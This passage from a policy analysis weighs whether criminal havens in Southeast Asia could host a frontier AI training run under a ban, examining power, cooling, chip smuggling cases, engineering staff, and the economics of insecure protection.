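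A power cut is worse than a broken chip, because it stops the whole site at once and can damage equipment. Afterwards the staff have to restart cooling, networks and servers in the right order, test them, and replace whatever did not come back on. Suppose a site lost power for four hours a day and needed another two hours to recover each time. A 100-day run would take at least 133 days, and each idle hour would waste about $290,000 of chip time at the rental price. Training with irregular power is still possible, and checkpoints would save most of the work, but the outages raise the cost of equipment that is already very expensive and shorten its life.

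Training can also disrupt its own power supply. The chips all draw more power while they calculate than while they wait for one another, so the site's demand can jump or fall by tens of megawatts within a second. If the run crashes, demand can drop by more than 100 megawatts almost instantly. Generators have to match demand from moment to moment to keep a grid's frequency stable. A change of this size barely affects a large grid, but it may trip a small grid's protection systems and black out its other customers. Batteries and special software can smooth the swings. Satellite images of Colossus 2 showed a battery facility connected to the building before the first chips were running.

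Cryptocurrency mines and scam compounds tolerate an unreliable electricity supply much better than a frontier training run does. A mine can shut down for an afternoon and lose only that afternoon's income, and a scam compound can run on generators. The 20.37 megawatts that Thailand cut off at the Myanmar border is about a tenth of what a training run the size of Grok 4's would use.

### How the heat gets out

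Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, which is hard to remove from an AI data centre because it comes from such a small space. One of Nvidia's newer racks, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 accelerators and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary data-centre rack. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat quickly enough, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains.

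Builders therefore put metal plates directly on the chips and pump a liquid through them. The liquid carries the heat out of the rack and passes it to a separate water loop, which takes it outside. Operators can use several kinds of equipment to release the heat there. A water-cooled chiller works like a refrigerator, moving the heat into another loop that runs to a tower, where some of the water evaporates. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air over its coils, so it needs far less water but usually more electricity. In suitable weather, large banks of fans and radiators can remove some of the heat without refrigeration.

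Colossus 2 had 121 air-cooled chillers by September 2025, enough for about 200 megawatts, and has since added several fields of large fans. A site for the 146,000-chip run would need about 120 chillers, plus pumps, pipes, heat exchangers and people who can maintain them. If the cooling stops, the chips have to slow down or shut off within minutes.

Water can be a constraint too. Epoch AI estimates from industry averages that training Grok 4 used about 750 million litres, roughly three quarters of it at the data centre and the rest in generating its electricity. A site with dry cooling would use less.

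A tropical climate makes cooling harder, since hot air carries away less heat and humid air slows evaporation, but it does not rule out large-scale computing in Southeast Asia. DayOne runs a data centre at Nusajaya, close to the equator in the Malaysian state of Johor, with an estimated 280,000 H100-equivalents by early 2026, about as many as Colossus 1. However, Johor has a dependable grid, a deep-water port and Singapore next door.

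### The grids of Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos

A country's electricity supply limits how much one customer can take. Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts would be about 5 per cent of America's generation, half of France's and 90 per cent of Britain's. A single site needs far less, and many rich countries could host one, but the countries best known for scam compounds have much smaller grids.

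Myanmar has about 7 gigawatts of generating capacity, but fuel shortages, war damage and poor maintenance have kept output closer to 3 gigawatts in recent years. That is well below demand, and households in Yangon have at times had power for only eight hours a day. At its peak, a training run the size of Grok 4's would use about a twelfth of that output. Colossus 2, which needs roughly 1.6 gigawatts including cooling, would use more than half. The militia-held areas where the compounds stand are even worse placed, because they are at the edge of the national grid and have depended on Thailand for electricity.

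Cambodia has a better supply, with about 5 gigawatts of capacity, mostly from coal and hydropower, and its cities no longer have constant power cuts. But much of the hydropower is unavailable in the dry season, and a drought in 2019 caused cuts of several hours a day. The largest ordinary customers in both countries are cement works, steel mills and big factories, which typically use tens of megawatts each. A training site with a 250-megawatt peak would need several times as much, and its owner would have to pay for new high-voltage lines and a substation before any chips could run.

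Laos is the most promising of the three. It has fewer than 8 million people and roughly 12 gigawatts of generating capacity, mainly from dams on the Mekong and its tributaries. A 250-megawatt load would be about 2 per cent of that capacity. Laos also has a well-known haven, the Golden Triangle Special Economic Zone, where scam businesses have operated for years around a casino.

However, Laos already exports around four fifths of its electricity, mostly to Thailand and Vietnam. Foreign investors financed many of the dams on the basis of long contracts with buyers there, and some of the biggest plants send their power directly across the border on dedicated lines. Nam Theun 2's owners, for example, built it to sell 1,000 of its 1,075 megawatts to Thailand. To supply a training site from such a plant, the government would have to break a contract that brings in foreign currency. Otherwise,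 it would have to build new dams and lines. In the dry season, when the rivers are low, Laos has to buy electricity back from its neighbours.

Laos has already sold power to a large computing industry. It began licensing cryptocurrency miners in 2021, and their combined use reached about 500 megawatts. In 2023 drought reduced the output of the dams, and the state utility cut the miners off. In 2025 officials said they would end the sales altogether and give the power to more useful industries, including AI data centres. Laos can therefore deliver power on the scale of a Grok 4 run, at least in a wet year, and the government may welcome lawful data centres. But a training run could also be cut off when power runs short. This would do more harm to the run than it did to the miners, who could wait for rain, because a run stopped halfway would lose months.

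Even with firm electricity, a Lao site would lack most of the other things a frontier training run needs. It would still need accelerators, backup generators, a cooling plant, spare parts and several independent fibre-optic links. Because Laos has no coast, every heavy item would have to cross a neighbour's territory.

### Bringing in gas turbines

A developer might avoid the grid altogether. Mobile gas turbines powered most of Grok 4's training, and xAI placed turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) finds that the largest projects proposed in the first half of 2026 would still generate all their own power. A haven might even have an advantage, because American air pollution rules limit diesel generators at large sites mainly to emergency use, and a militia is unlikely to enforce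 similar rules.

A weak grid therefore does not rule out a training site, but turbines are hard to buy, move and maintain. The largest mobile units produce about 30 megawatts each, so a peak of 250 megawatts requires nine, plus spares for maintenance and breakdowns. Each unit arrives on several heavy trailers and needs regular servicing by specialists with the right parts. Only a few companies make them, and those companies have long waiting lists and a lot to lose from a sanctions case. A determined buyer could probably collect ten second-hand units, but a site like Colossus 2 would need more than fifty.

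Fuel is a bigger difficulty because the turbines need it every day. At a typical efficiency of about 35 per cent, they would burn some 1.2 million cubic metres of natural gas a day to produce an average of 190 megawatts. Only a pipeline or a gas terminal can reasonably supply that much, and Cambodia and Laos have neither. Myanmar produces gas offshore and exports it to China and Thailand, but the military government and its foreign partners control the pipelines. A site that ran on that gas would need the state as its supplier, and might be better described as a state project than a haven.

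The alternative is diesel, which the scam compounds use. At a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, the run would burn more than 1.1 million litres a day. A large road tanker holds about 30,000 litres, so one would have to arrive every 38 minutes, day and night, for 100 days. At the $2 a litre that smugglers charged in Myawaddy, the fuel would cost about $230 million. A developer that could afford the chips could also afford the fuel, but would find it harder to get that many tankers through after a neighbouring country has banned fuel exports.

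All of this equipment is hard to conceal because turbines, fuel tanks and chillers have to stand outdoors. Scattering the generators around the district wouldn't help, since their cables would still have to lead to one building.

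## Getting accelerators and engineers into a haven

Some criminal networks could afford the accelerators and engineers needed to train a frontier model, but they might not find anyone to sell them the chips or do the work. In October 2025, American prosecutors moved to seize about $15 billion in bitcoin from Chen Zhi, the chairman of Prince Group, which is more than a site for a Grok 4-sized run would cost. Very few companies make accelerators, and few engineers have trained a frontier model, so a network that is turned away has few alternatives. It would have more choice when buying chillers and diesel, which many companies sell.

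### Who makes the chips and who may buy them

An accelerator starts as a disc of silicon. A factory uses a lithography machine to print circuits on the disc with light, then cuts the disc into small rectangles called logic dies, which do the arithmetic. Another factory mounts the dies beside stacks of very fast memory and connects them with thousands of tiny wires, a step called advanced packaging.

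*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies can do each step in making AI chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic dies and dominates the packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, although a Chinese company, CXMT, has begun to produce some. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex. A developer in a haven would therefore have to get finished chips from the usual companies or one of their customers.

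A company needs a licence from the US Commerce Department to send advanced chips to certain countries, and so does anyone who later re-exports them. A reseller in Malaysia can therefore break American law by sending a server to China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restored the licence requirement for several groups of countries, including Myanmar, Cambodia, Laos and Russia. The rule also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of smuggling, but it exempts buyers with headquarters in America.

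The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. Cambodia's government has much more reason to take that seriously than a militia in Karen State does, because Cambodia sells a lot of clothing to America.

Enforcement has been uneven. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) says the November rule followed reports that the department had deliberately ignored smuggling. Most of the known smuggling therefore happened under fairly soft enforcement,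 and governments serious about a training ban could probably stop more of it.

Export controls depend heavily on sellers. A server company asks each buyer who will use the machines and where, and it may later visit the buyer's warehouse to count them. Sellers can also refuse to help customers who got the chips illegally. Nvidia told The Wire China that it provides no support or repairs for restricted products, and called building data centres from smuggled ones "a nonstarter".

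Repairs would be a real problem, though Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so. At the rate Meta recorded with Llama 3, accelerators and their memory would fail about 4,000 times in a 100-day run on 146,000 H100s. Restarting the machine clears many of these faults, but some chips need repair or replacement. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* leaves open how well outside engineers can manage without Nvidia. Some can, as Reuters reported in 2025 that small workshops in Shenzhen were fixing banned Nvidia chips, up to 500 a month at one of them. A haven would need workshops like these and a large stock of spares.

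### How far smuggling has gone

The largest American smuggling case concerns servers from Super Micro, a Californian manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, one of its founders, Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Many of the servers allegedly went from American factories to Taiwan and then to the buyer, before a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers were sent to China this way in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

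Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in an August 2025 check, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), but prosecutors say these were dummies and the real machines were already in China. A surveillance camera later recorded Sun helping to prepare dummies for a Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. The published allegations do not include how investigators first learned of the scheme.

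Sun pleaded guilty in November 2026. Liaw denies the charges and Chang is still at large. In December prosecutors charged another man, Sam Shao, and alleged that the group had diverted servers partly for a company called Megaspeed and its customers (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of those chips may have gone to China.

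Operation Gatekeeper, another American investigation, concerned a much smaller scheme. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, agreed to buy about 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from Lenovo for around $160 million and lied about who would use them. The first 480 or so flew from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong. In February 2025 Commerce Department agents stopped the next shipment in Atlanta, so the smugglers switched to warehouses around New York. Workers there covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN, and sent the chips out through Canada.

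In May the agents got a tip about pallets of chips in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent went to look, and his colleagues then quietly removed the chips. The Wire China reports that the smugglers, assuming the chips had been stolen, paid a $1 million ransom into a government-controlled account. The Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* puts the value of the seized chips at more than $50 million. Hsu has pleaded guilty, and two other men deny the charges.

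Other cases are smaller still. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes a plan to send millions of dollars' worth of chips to China through Thailand. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips reached China, which would be about 600 chips if each server held eight.

The agents in New Jersey needed a tip from someone who had been promised no reward, so other schemes have surely escaped notice. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk ran a similar simulation for 2025 and got a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. News of the Super Micro case alone had raised the median from 240,000, which suggests how little anyone knows about the total.

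The table compares these quantities with the 146,000 H100s needed for a 100-day run the size of Grok 4's. The Super Micro rows use an assumed price of $35,000 per chip, including its share of the server's cost. The newer chips in some of these servers are faster than an H100 but also cost more.

| Chips | Approximate number | Share of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper, whole order | 7,000 | 5% |
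| Super Micro case, diverted in spring 2025 | 15,000 | 10% |
| Super Micro case, all purchases | 71,000 | 49% |
| Smuggled into China in 2024, median estimate | 140,000 | 96% |
| Smuggled into China in 2025, median estimate | 312,000 | 214% |

Smuggling in total is large enough to supply a frontier training run, and it may already have supplied one. The Wire China cites a Reuters report in which an unnamed American official said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on banned Nvidia chips.

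A developer in a haven would find it harder to get that many chips. The chips that reach China are spread among many buyers, but this developer would need nearly half of a year's supply for itself, all in one building. It would be bidding against Chinese technology companies that can use the chips in legal data centres with experienced staff. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like Gatekeeper are unlikely to produce clusters of a hundred thousand chips or more.

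Location might help a haven a little, because much of the traffic in smuggled chips already passes through Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. A scam boss with contacts at the right warehouse could plausibly get a few thousand chips across the border into Myanmar or Cambodia. If China joined a training ban and enforced it, some smugglers would lose their best customers and might look for new ones in the havens. But a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about twice as many servers as the Super Micro scheme bought, and that scheme relied on insiders at the manufacturer and a buyer that looked legitimate.

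### Chips without a known owner

Smuggled chips are only part of what is missing from public records. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's data on about 20.2 million frontier chips (probably counted in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's total in that unit is also about 20 million). Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

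Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify many of these owners, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Those chips would be enough for seven training runs the size of Grok 4's, so a secret run can't be ruled out for lack of chips. A million chips is also a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

Untraced accelerators may still have legitimate owners. Universities, hospitals, banks and small cloud companies all buy accelerators, and few publish how many they have. There is also no sign that the untraced chips are in one place. A million chips divided among a thousand owners would be no use for a frontier run unless someone brought them together.

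But a chip with a known owner can still be in an unknown place. Epoch AI has found the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large sites. The count is also becoming out of date, because Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce another 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which would more than double the world's stock. If the same share stays untraced, the number of untraced chips will more than double too.

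### What Huawei managed at Horinger

Huawei is much better placed than any criminal group to build a large AI data centre. It designs its own accelerators, has the Chinese state behind it and can build openly. Workers began clearing land for its data centre at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building opened 20 months later. By August 2026 three buildings held 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), at a cost of $6.4 billion. Their combined capacity is at most 7 per cent of Colossus 2's.

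Export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China, so its factories can't print circuits as densely as TSMC can. Memory limits Chinese chip production even more. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

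Horinger is a slightly easier test than it looks, though. Huawei's 2026 output would fill the site more than ten times over, so the company evidently sends most of its chips elsewhere. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing, including what Chinese companies rent abroad. The country could presumably concentrate far more in one place than it has at Horinger. In theory, even Horinger could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about six months, although less mature software would probably slow it down.

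China could train a mid-2025 frontier model with its own equipment, but a haven has no chip designer, factory or stockpile of foreign parts. Huawei had all three and still needed nearly three years to install about half the chips required for one 100-day training run.

### What the engineers do and what they earn

The credits on technical papers are a better guide than company headcount to how many people it takes to build a model. Leading AI companies employ thousands, but many of them work on products, sales or research that a criminal developer could skip. Meta named more than 500 people in its paper on Llama 3. DeepSeek named about 200 for its V3 model in 2024, including data annotators and business staff. V3 took less than 1 per cent as much computing to train as Grok 4, so 200 is probably close to the minimum for a competitive model, at least without much help from AI.

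Some of these people collect and clean the data. Others run the preliminary experiments, or write the software that divides the work among thousands of chips. Once the main run starts, engineers take turns watching it day and night. They track the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data and should fall steadily. If it suddenly jumps, they have to decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier checkpoint, skip some of the data or change a setting. The cause may be a bad batch of text, a programming mistake or a faulty chip that keeps running but gives wrong results.

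Meta published the logbook from training OPT-175B, a small run in 2021 and 2022 that used 992 accelerators for about two months. Engineers had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and swapped out more than 100 servers. They also changed settings mid-run to stop the loss from exploding. Companies have since automated much of this work, but a new team would probably still do a lot of it by hand.

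Engineers who can train frontier models are expensive. OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, and Meta offered a few researchers packages worth more than $100 million. A haven developer who hired 300 people at $2 million each would spend $600 million a year, which is a lot for a scam network but less than a tenth of the cost of the site.

Money would not remove the legal risk, however. A researcher who can earn millions lawfully has little reason to risk prison. Anyone who took the job would have to live under a militia's protection or avoid travelling to most rich countries. A ban would weaken this obstacle by ending many of the lawful jobs. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, Japan and the European Union had a similar worry, and helped pay former weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

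Havens also differ greatly in the engineers they already have. Russia has excellent programmers and technology companies that train their own models, so a gang with friends in the security services might recruit a decent team in Moscow. But Russia lacks chips. Chervonenkis, the largest Russian machine on the public list of supercomputers, has about 1,600 Nvidia A100s, an older and weaker chip than the H100.

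### Why trafficking does not help much

Scam compounds get workers by luring them with fake job offers and then refusing to let them leave. This works because almost anyone who can type can learn the job, and the boss can see each day how many victims a worker has contacted and how much money has come in. If one captive escapes, another can take over the same script.

Very few people know how to run a frontier training job, and most of them have employers, colleagues and embassies who would notice if they were kidnapped. A captive engineer would also be hard to supervise. The effects of a poor choice of data may not show up for weeks, and only another expert could tell whether the choice was deliberate. A resentful captive could ruin months of work by changing a few lines of code. The engineer would also need a computer with access to the whole system, and probably to the internet, which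 would give them many chances to call for help.

Coercion has produced advanced technology before. Stalin's government made imprisoned engineers design weapons, and Andrei Tupolev's team designed a successful bomber, the Tu-2, while in prison. But the Soviet police could arrest almost anyone in a large national aircraft industry, and the prisoners could hope for release if the design worked. A militia has no such industry to take engineers from. It could more easily force people to pour concrete or carry servers, and perhaps to label data, than to do engineering work.

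### Remote staff and AI

The engineers don't have to live in the haven. Frontier developers already control their data centres from offices hundreds of kilometres away, and xAI's staff in California could work on the cluster in Memphis over the internet. Thousands of North Korean computer workers have taken remote jobs at Western companies under false names, and some have kept them for years, so secret remote technical work is clearly possible. A developer in a haven could spread its engineers across several countries and pay them in cryptocurrency.

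This would solve much of the recruitment problem, but each remote engineer would still be committing a crime wherever the ban applied, and one arrest could reveal the whole project. The site would also need technicians on site to connect cables, fix leaks and replace broken parts. Some experienced people seem willing to take such work. One of the men charged in Operation Gatekeeper was joint chief executive of a data-centre installation company, and prosecutors say he organised a team, including at least four of the company's employees, to inspect the smuggled chips.

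AI reduces the need for people further. It now writes most of the code at leading companies and does a growing share of their research. An AI agent can read error logs, restart a failed job, write training software and design the next experiment. The developers of the strongest models run them on their own servers and can close a suspicious account. But a haven could run an open-weight model on its own chips and get help that is nearly as good. Work that took DeepSeek 200 people might then take a few dozen, and perhaps fewer if the models keep improving.

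The shortage of engineers therefore only weakly supports the second premise, and that support is getting weaker. AI does less to relieve the shortage of accelerators. Better software can get more out of each accelerator, but an AI system doing research still needs accelerators to run on and to train models that test its ideas.

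## Expensive fixed property under protection that can be withdrawn

A developer who got chips, power and engineers into a haven would own about $8 billion of buildings and equipment there, with no court to defend its ownership. The third premise includes the claim that havens cannot protect such a site for long enough. Decades ago, economists and political scientists studying bookmakers, copper mines and warlords worked out most of the reasons to doubt such protection.

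### Why illegal firms stay small

In the mid-1970s Peter Reuter and Jonathan Rubinstein studied bookmaking, loansharking and illegal lotteries in New York, where officials believed the Mafia controlled everything. They mostly found small, competing firms that often did not last long. Reuter explained why in *The Organization of Illegal Markets*, a 1985 National Institute of Justice essay. An illegal firm cannot enforce a contract in court, the police may seize its property whenever they find it, and everyone who works there risks prison.

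Reuter thought the lack of outside finance might limit the growth of criminal businesses more than anything else. A bank that lends to an airline can read its audited accounts and repossess the planes if it stops paying, but someone who lends to a heroin dealer can do neither. An accountant who audited several gangs would know enough to ruin all of them, and so would make an ideal informant. The lender may also lose everything if the boss dies or goes to prison, because the firm hardly exists without its boss. Even a careful boss cannot prove to a lender that the business is safer than its reckless competitors.

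Illegal firms therefore grow mainly out of their own profits. This is easy for a heroin importer, who might double the firm's capital with one successful shipment, but harder for an illegal lottery. It would be harder still for a frontier developer, which earns nothing until the model is finished. The developer would need to have the whole $8 billion already or find backers willing to provide it on trust.

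Reuter adds that the risk of seizure matters most in trades that need a lot of fixed capital. He would not expect big, conspicuous breweries to keep operating if America banned beer again. A data centre is more like a brewery than a bookmaker, because it is conspicuous and needs a lot of fixed capital. Reuter also expects an illegal employer to split staff into small groups that know little about each other, since any of them might inform. A training team could be split up to some extent, but most of its engineers would have to know roughly what they were building.

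This argument applies only partly to havens, because Reuter was writing about firms whose local police might want to catch them. He also allows that where a single agency controls all enforcement, it can protect one favoured firm and shut down its rivals. A haven with a strong host is rather like that case. Havens also attract some outside finance. In June 2026 the American government sanctioned "investors in scam compounds" linked to Prince Group, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans*. But a new office block can bring in rent within months, so its investors don't have to trust anyone for long.

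### How the host gains the upper hand

Even a well-funded developer would have to worry about what the host might demand later. The economist Raymond Vernon described this problem in a 1971 book about multinational companies, and it became known as the obsolescing bargain. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) explain how it works in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. Before a mining company invests, it can choose between several countries, so governments offer it good terms. Once it has dug the mine, it can't move it, so the government can raise taxes, impose new conditions or take over the business.

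Many governments did this to foreign oil and mining companies in the 1970s, but the outcome varied even then. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Anaconda received no compensation, while Kennecott, which had cultivated allies in Chile and abroad, got nearly all its money back. Oil companies in Canada defeated an unwelcome energy policy by moving their rigs out, cancelling investments and getting the US government to intervene.

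Vernon's theory also fits factories much less well than mines. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries and found no general tendency for the host to gain power. Where the technology kept changing, the companies kept their position for a long time, and some may have grown stronger, because the host needed them for the next product as well as the current one. According to Kobrin, Vernon himself had accepted that foreign firms regained their advantage when an industry became more technical or its efficient scale grew.

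A frontier training site is an extremely technical investment. A militia that seized one could not finish the training run, and within a few years it would need new chips that only the developer knew how to get. This gives the developer some protection against seizure. But the companies in Kobrin's study were legal businesses with other factories, export markets and a home government that might complain on their behalf. A developer breaking an international ban would have none of these advantages.

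A data centre would also have few local allies, because it employs few people and buys most of what it needs from far away. Eden and colleagues report that car makers in Mexico became stronger after they arrived, partly because so many local firms came to depend on them. Landlords, shopkeepers and restaurants depend on a scam town in a similar way, and they lose money if it closes.

### Rulers who expect to lose power

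Some hosts won't bargain patiently for a larger share. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) compares rulers to two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on. A stationary bandit, who expects to keep control of a territory, does better by taking a regular share and protecting people from other thieves, so that they keep producing things he can tax. Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s, whose subjects apparently preferred his heavy taxes to raids by roving gangs.

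A ruler's incentive to seize property depends on how long the ruler expects to stay in power. A ruler who thinks only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the taxes it will yield in that year. The ruler can promise not to seize assets, but no judge is independent enough to enforce the promise. Olson concludes that people can never completely trust such promises, even from a ruler who means them, because the ruler might later become insecure or have no clear successor.

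The accelerators and servers for a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost roughly $5 billion, and smugglers have shown that there are plenty of buyers in China. If a host could sell the hardware for half price and expected to hold power for only one more year, then to gain more by leaving it alone than by seizing it, the host would need more than $2.5 billion in fees that year, or about a thousand times the annual rent on the three leased buildings at Royal Hill.

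A host with many other tenants might still hold back, because robbing one would frighten the rest. This matters to a militia that lives on rent from scam operations. But the deterrent works best when the tenants are worth about the same to the host, and a single site with $5 billion of portable equipment may be worth more than all the host's other business combined.

### A simple model of the risk

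A short calculation with invented risk figures illustrates how much this insecurity could cost, assuming the site is a business that has to pay for itself.

Suppose the developer spends all the money at the start, builds for T years, and then earns a steady net income until protection ends and the developer loses everything. Let K be the site's cost by opening day, including interest. The yearly risk of losing protection is h, and r is the discount rate, which reflects that later income is worth less.

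The chance that the site survives until opening day is e^(−hT). If it does, an income of y dollars a year is worth y ÷ (h + r) on that day, because each future dollar may never arrive, and will arrive late if it does. Multiplying the two gives the expected value of the income, which must be at least K. Rearranged, the condition is:

y ≥ K(h + r)e^(hT)

With h = 0.5, protection lasts two years on average, and the chance of keeping it for a full year is about 61 per cent. If r is 0.1 and building takes a year and a half, the site must earn about 127 per cent of its cost every year. With h = 0.02, which might be a reasonable value for a safe country, it must earn about 12 per cent. If the site cost $8 billion by opening day, it would have to earn roughly $10 billion a year in the haven and $1 billion a year in the safe country.

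The result depends heavily on h, the yearly risk of losing protection, which nobody has measured. A value of 0.5 looks too high for the best-protected criminals. American prosecutors allege that Prince Group's founder, Chen Zhi, ran its scam business from about 2015, and Cambodia did not hand him over to China until January 2026. A value of 0.1 would fit that record better, and the site would then need to earn only 23 per cent of its cost. But Prince Group is famous partly because it lasted so long, and many smaller gangs lose their protection sooner.

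A frontier training site is also likely to face a higher risk than a scam compound in the same place. Governments that had agreed to ban frontier training would probably press the host harder than they do over fraud, and the host's temptation to seize the equipment grows with its value. The formula treats this risk, h, as fixed, but in practice a developer might raise it simply by bringing in the servers.

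### Resale and ageing chips

The assumption that the developer loses everything is too harsh if some of the equipment can leave. If the developer always recovered a share s of the money it originally spent, the condition would become:

y ≥ K(h(1 − s) + r)e^(hT)

At h = 0.5, recovering half the money would reduce the income needed from 127 to 74 per cent of K. Recovering that much is conceivable, because servers with advanced accelerators are easy to sell and worth a lot for their weight. But 18,000 of them would weigh more than 2,000 tonnes, and the developer would have to get them past the people who had just withdrawn their protection. It might get a few lorry-loads out, but it would have to leave the cooling plant, cables and building behind.

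A developer could reduce its exposure more reliably by buying the servers last. Epoch AI estimates that the facility, land and utility works make up only about a third of a data centre's cost. If the developer spent that third at the start and bought the servers on opening day only if the protection had held, it would need to earn about 81 per cent of K a year at h = 0.5. That is well below 127 per cent, but still nearly seven times what the safe site needs under the original assumptions.

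AI chips lose value quickly because each new generation does the same work more cheaply. This narrows the gap between the haven and the safe country, since losing the distant future matters less when equipment goes out of date within a few years anyway. If the site's income fell by 30 per cent a year (in the formula, this adds 0.3 to h + r), the income needed in the first year would rise to about 191 per cent of K in the haven and 43 per cent in the safe country. The haven would still need about four times as much income as the safe country, instead of ten times as much.

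### Carrying the weights out

The biggest weakness in this argument is that a developer might want only the finished model and not care about running the site for years. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about a terabyte, so someone could carry it out on a portable drive. The developer would then need protection only until training ends.

With h = 0.5, a 100-day run on a cluster that already exists has an 87 per cent chance of finishing before the protection fails. If the developer must first spend two years building the cluster, the chance falls to 32 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of risk. Its middle case assumes a build time of seven and a half months, which is how long xAI took to get the first part of Colossus 2 running. The last column repeats the earlier business calculation, with no resale or ageing.

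| Yearly risk h | Run on existing cluster succeeds | 7.5 months of building, then run | Two years of building, then run | Yearly income needed, as share of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99% | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 91% | 80% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 80% | 57% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 64% | 32% | 127% |
| 1 | 76% | 41% | 10% | 493% |

Protection that lasts ten years on average is good enough for a single training run, even if the data centre takes two years to build. If protection lasts only two years on average (h = 0.5), the project is a bad gamble, though a rich enough buyer might accept it. If the developer spent $8 billion and could recover only the model, the model would have to be worth about $25 billion to justify a 32 per cent chance of success. With a ready-built cluster at the same price, the model would have to be worth only about $9 billion.

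A developer who plans to leave could also promise the host the whole cluster when training ends. The host would then have a reason to guard the site and little reason to seize equipment it was about to receive anyway. Vernon's problem arises when the investor wants to keep the mine, but this developer would not want to keep the cluster. An insecure host might still seize the chips as soon as they arrived, but a patient one could find this an excellent deal.

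The plan is most vulnerable before and during the run. A haven is unlikely to have a suitable cluster already, so most of the risk comes during construction, when there are no weights to take elsewhere. The developer may also need more than one run. At the companies that Denain and Wu examined, final training runs accounted for about 10 to 23 per cent of spending on research computing. If a developer did all that research on a cluster just large enough to finish the final run in 100 days, the whole programme would take about 440 to 1,040 days. At h = 0.5, the chance of completing it would be 55 per cent for the shortest programme and 24 per cent for the longest, even if the cluster already existed. The developer could improve these odds by doing smaller experiments somewhere legal.

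A developer that lost protection halfway through a training run would not necessarily lose the work. Engineers could copy a checkpoint abroad, as they could the finished weights, and resume training from it later. But they would need another cluster of similar size, and a developer with access to one would probably not have started in a militia's territory.

### What Prince Group shows about money and property

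Prince Group is the best test of whether a criminal network could pay for any of this. According to the Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*, Chen, the group's chairman, had personally held the private keys (the secret codes needed to spend the coins) to the $15 billion in bitcoin that prosecutors moved to seize. The group had dozens of businesses in more than 30 countries, unlike Reuter's small New York bookmakers. *US Slaps New Round of Sanctions on Cambodia's Prince Group* (Young, Davies and Yan, 2026) reports that Prince Group rejects the allegations.

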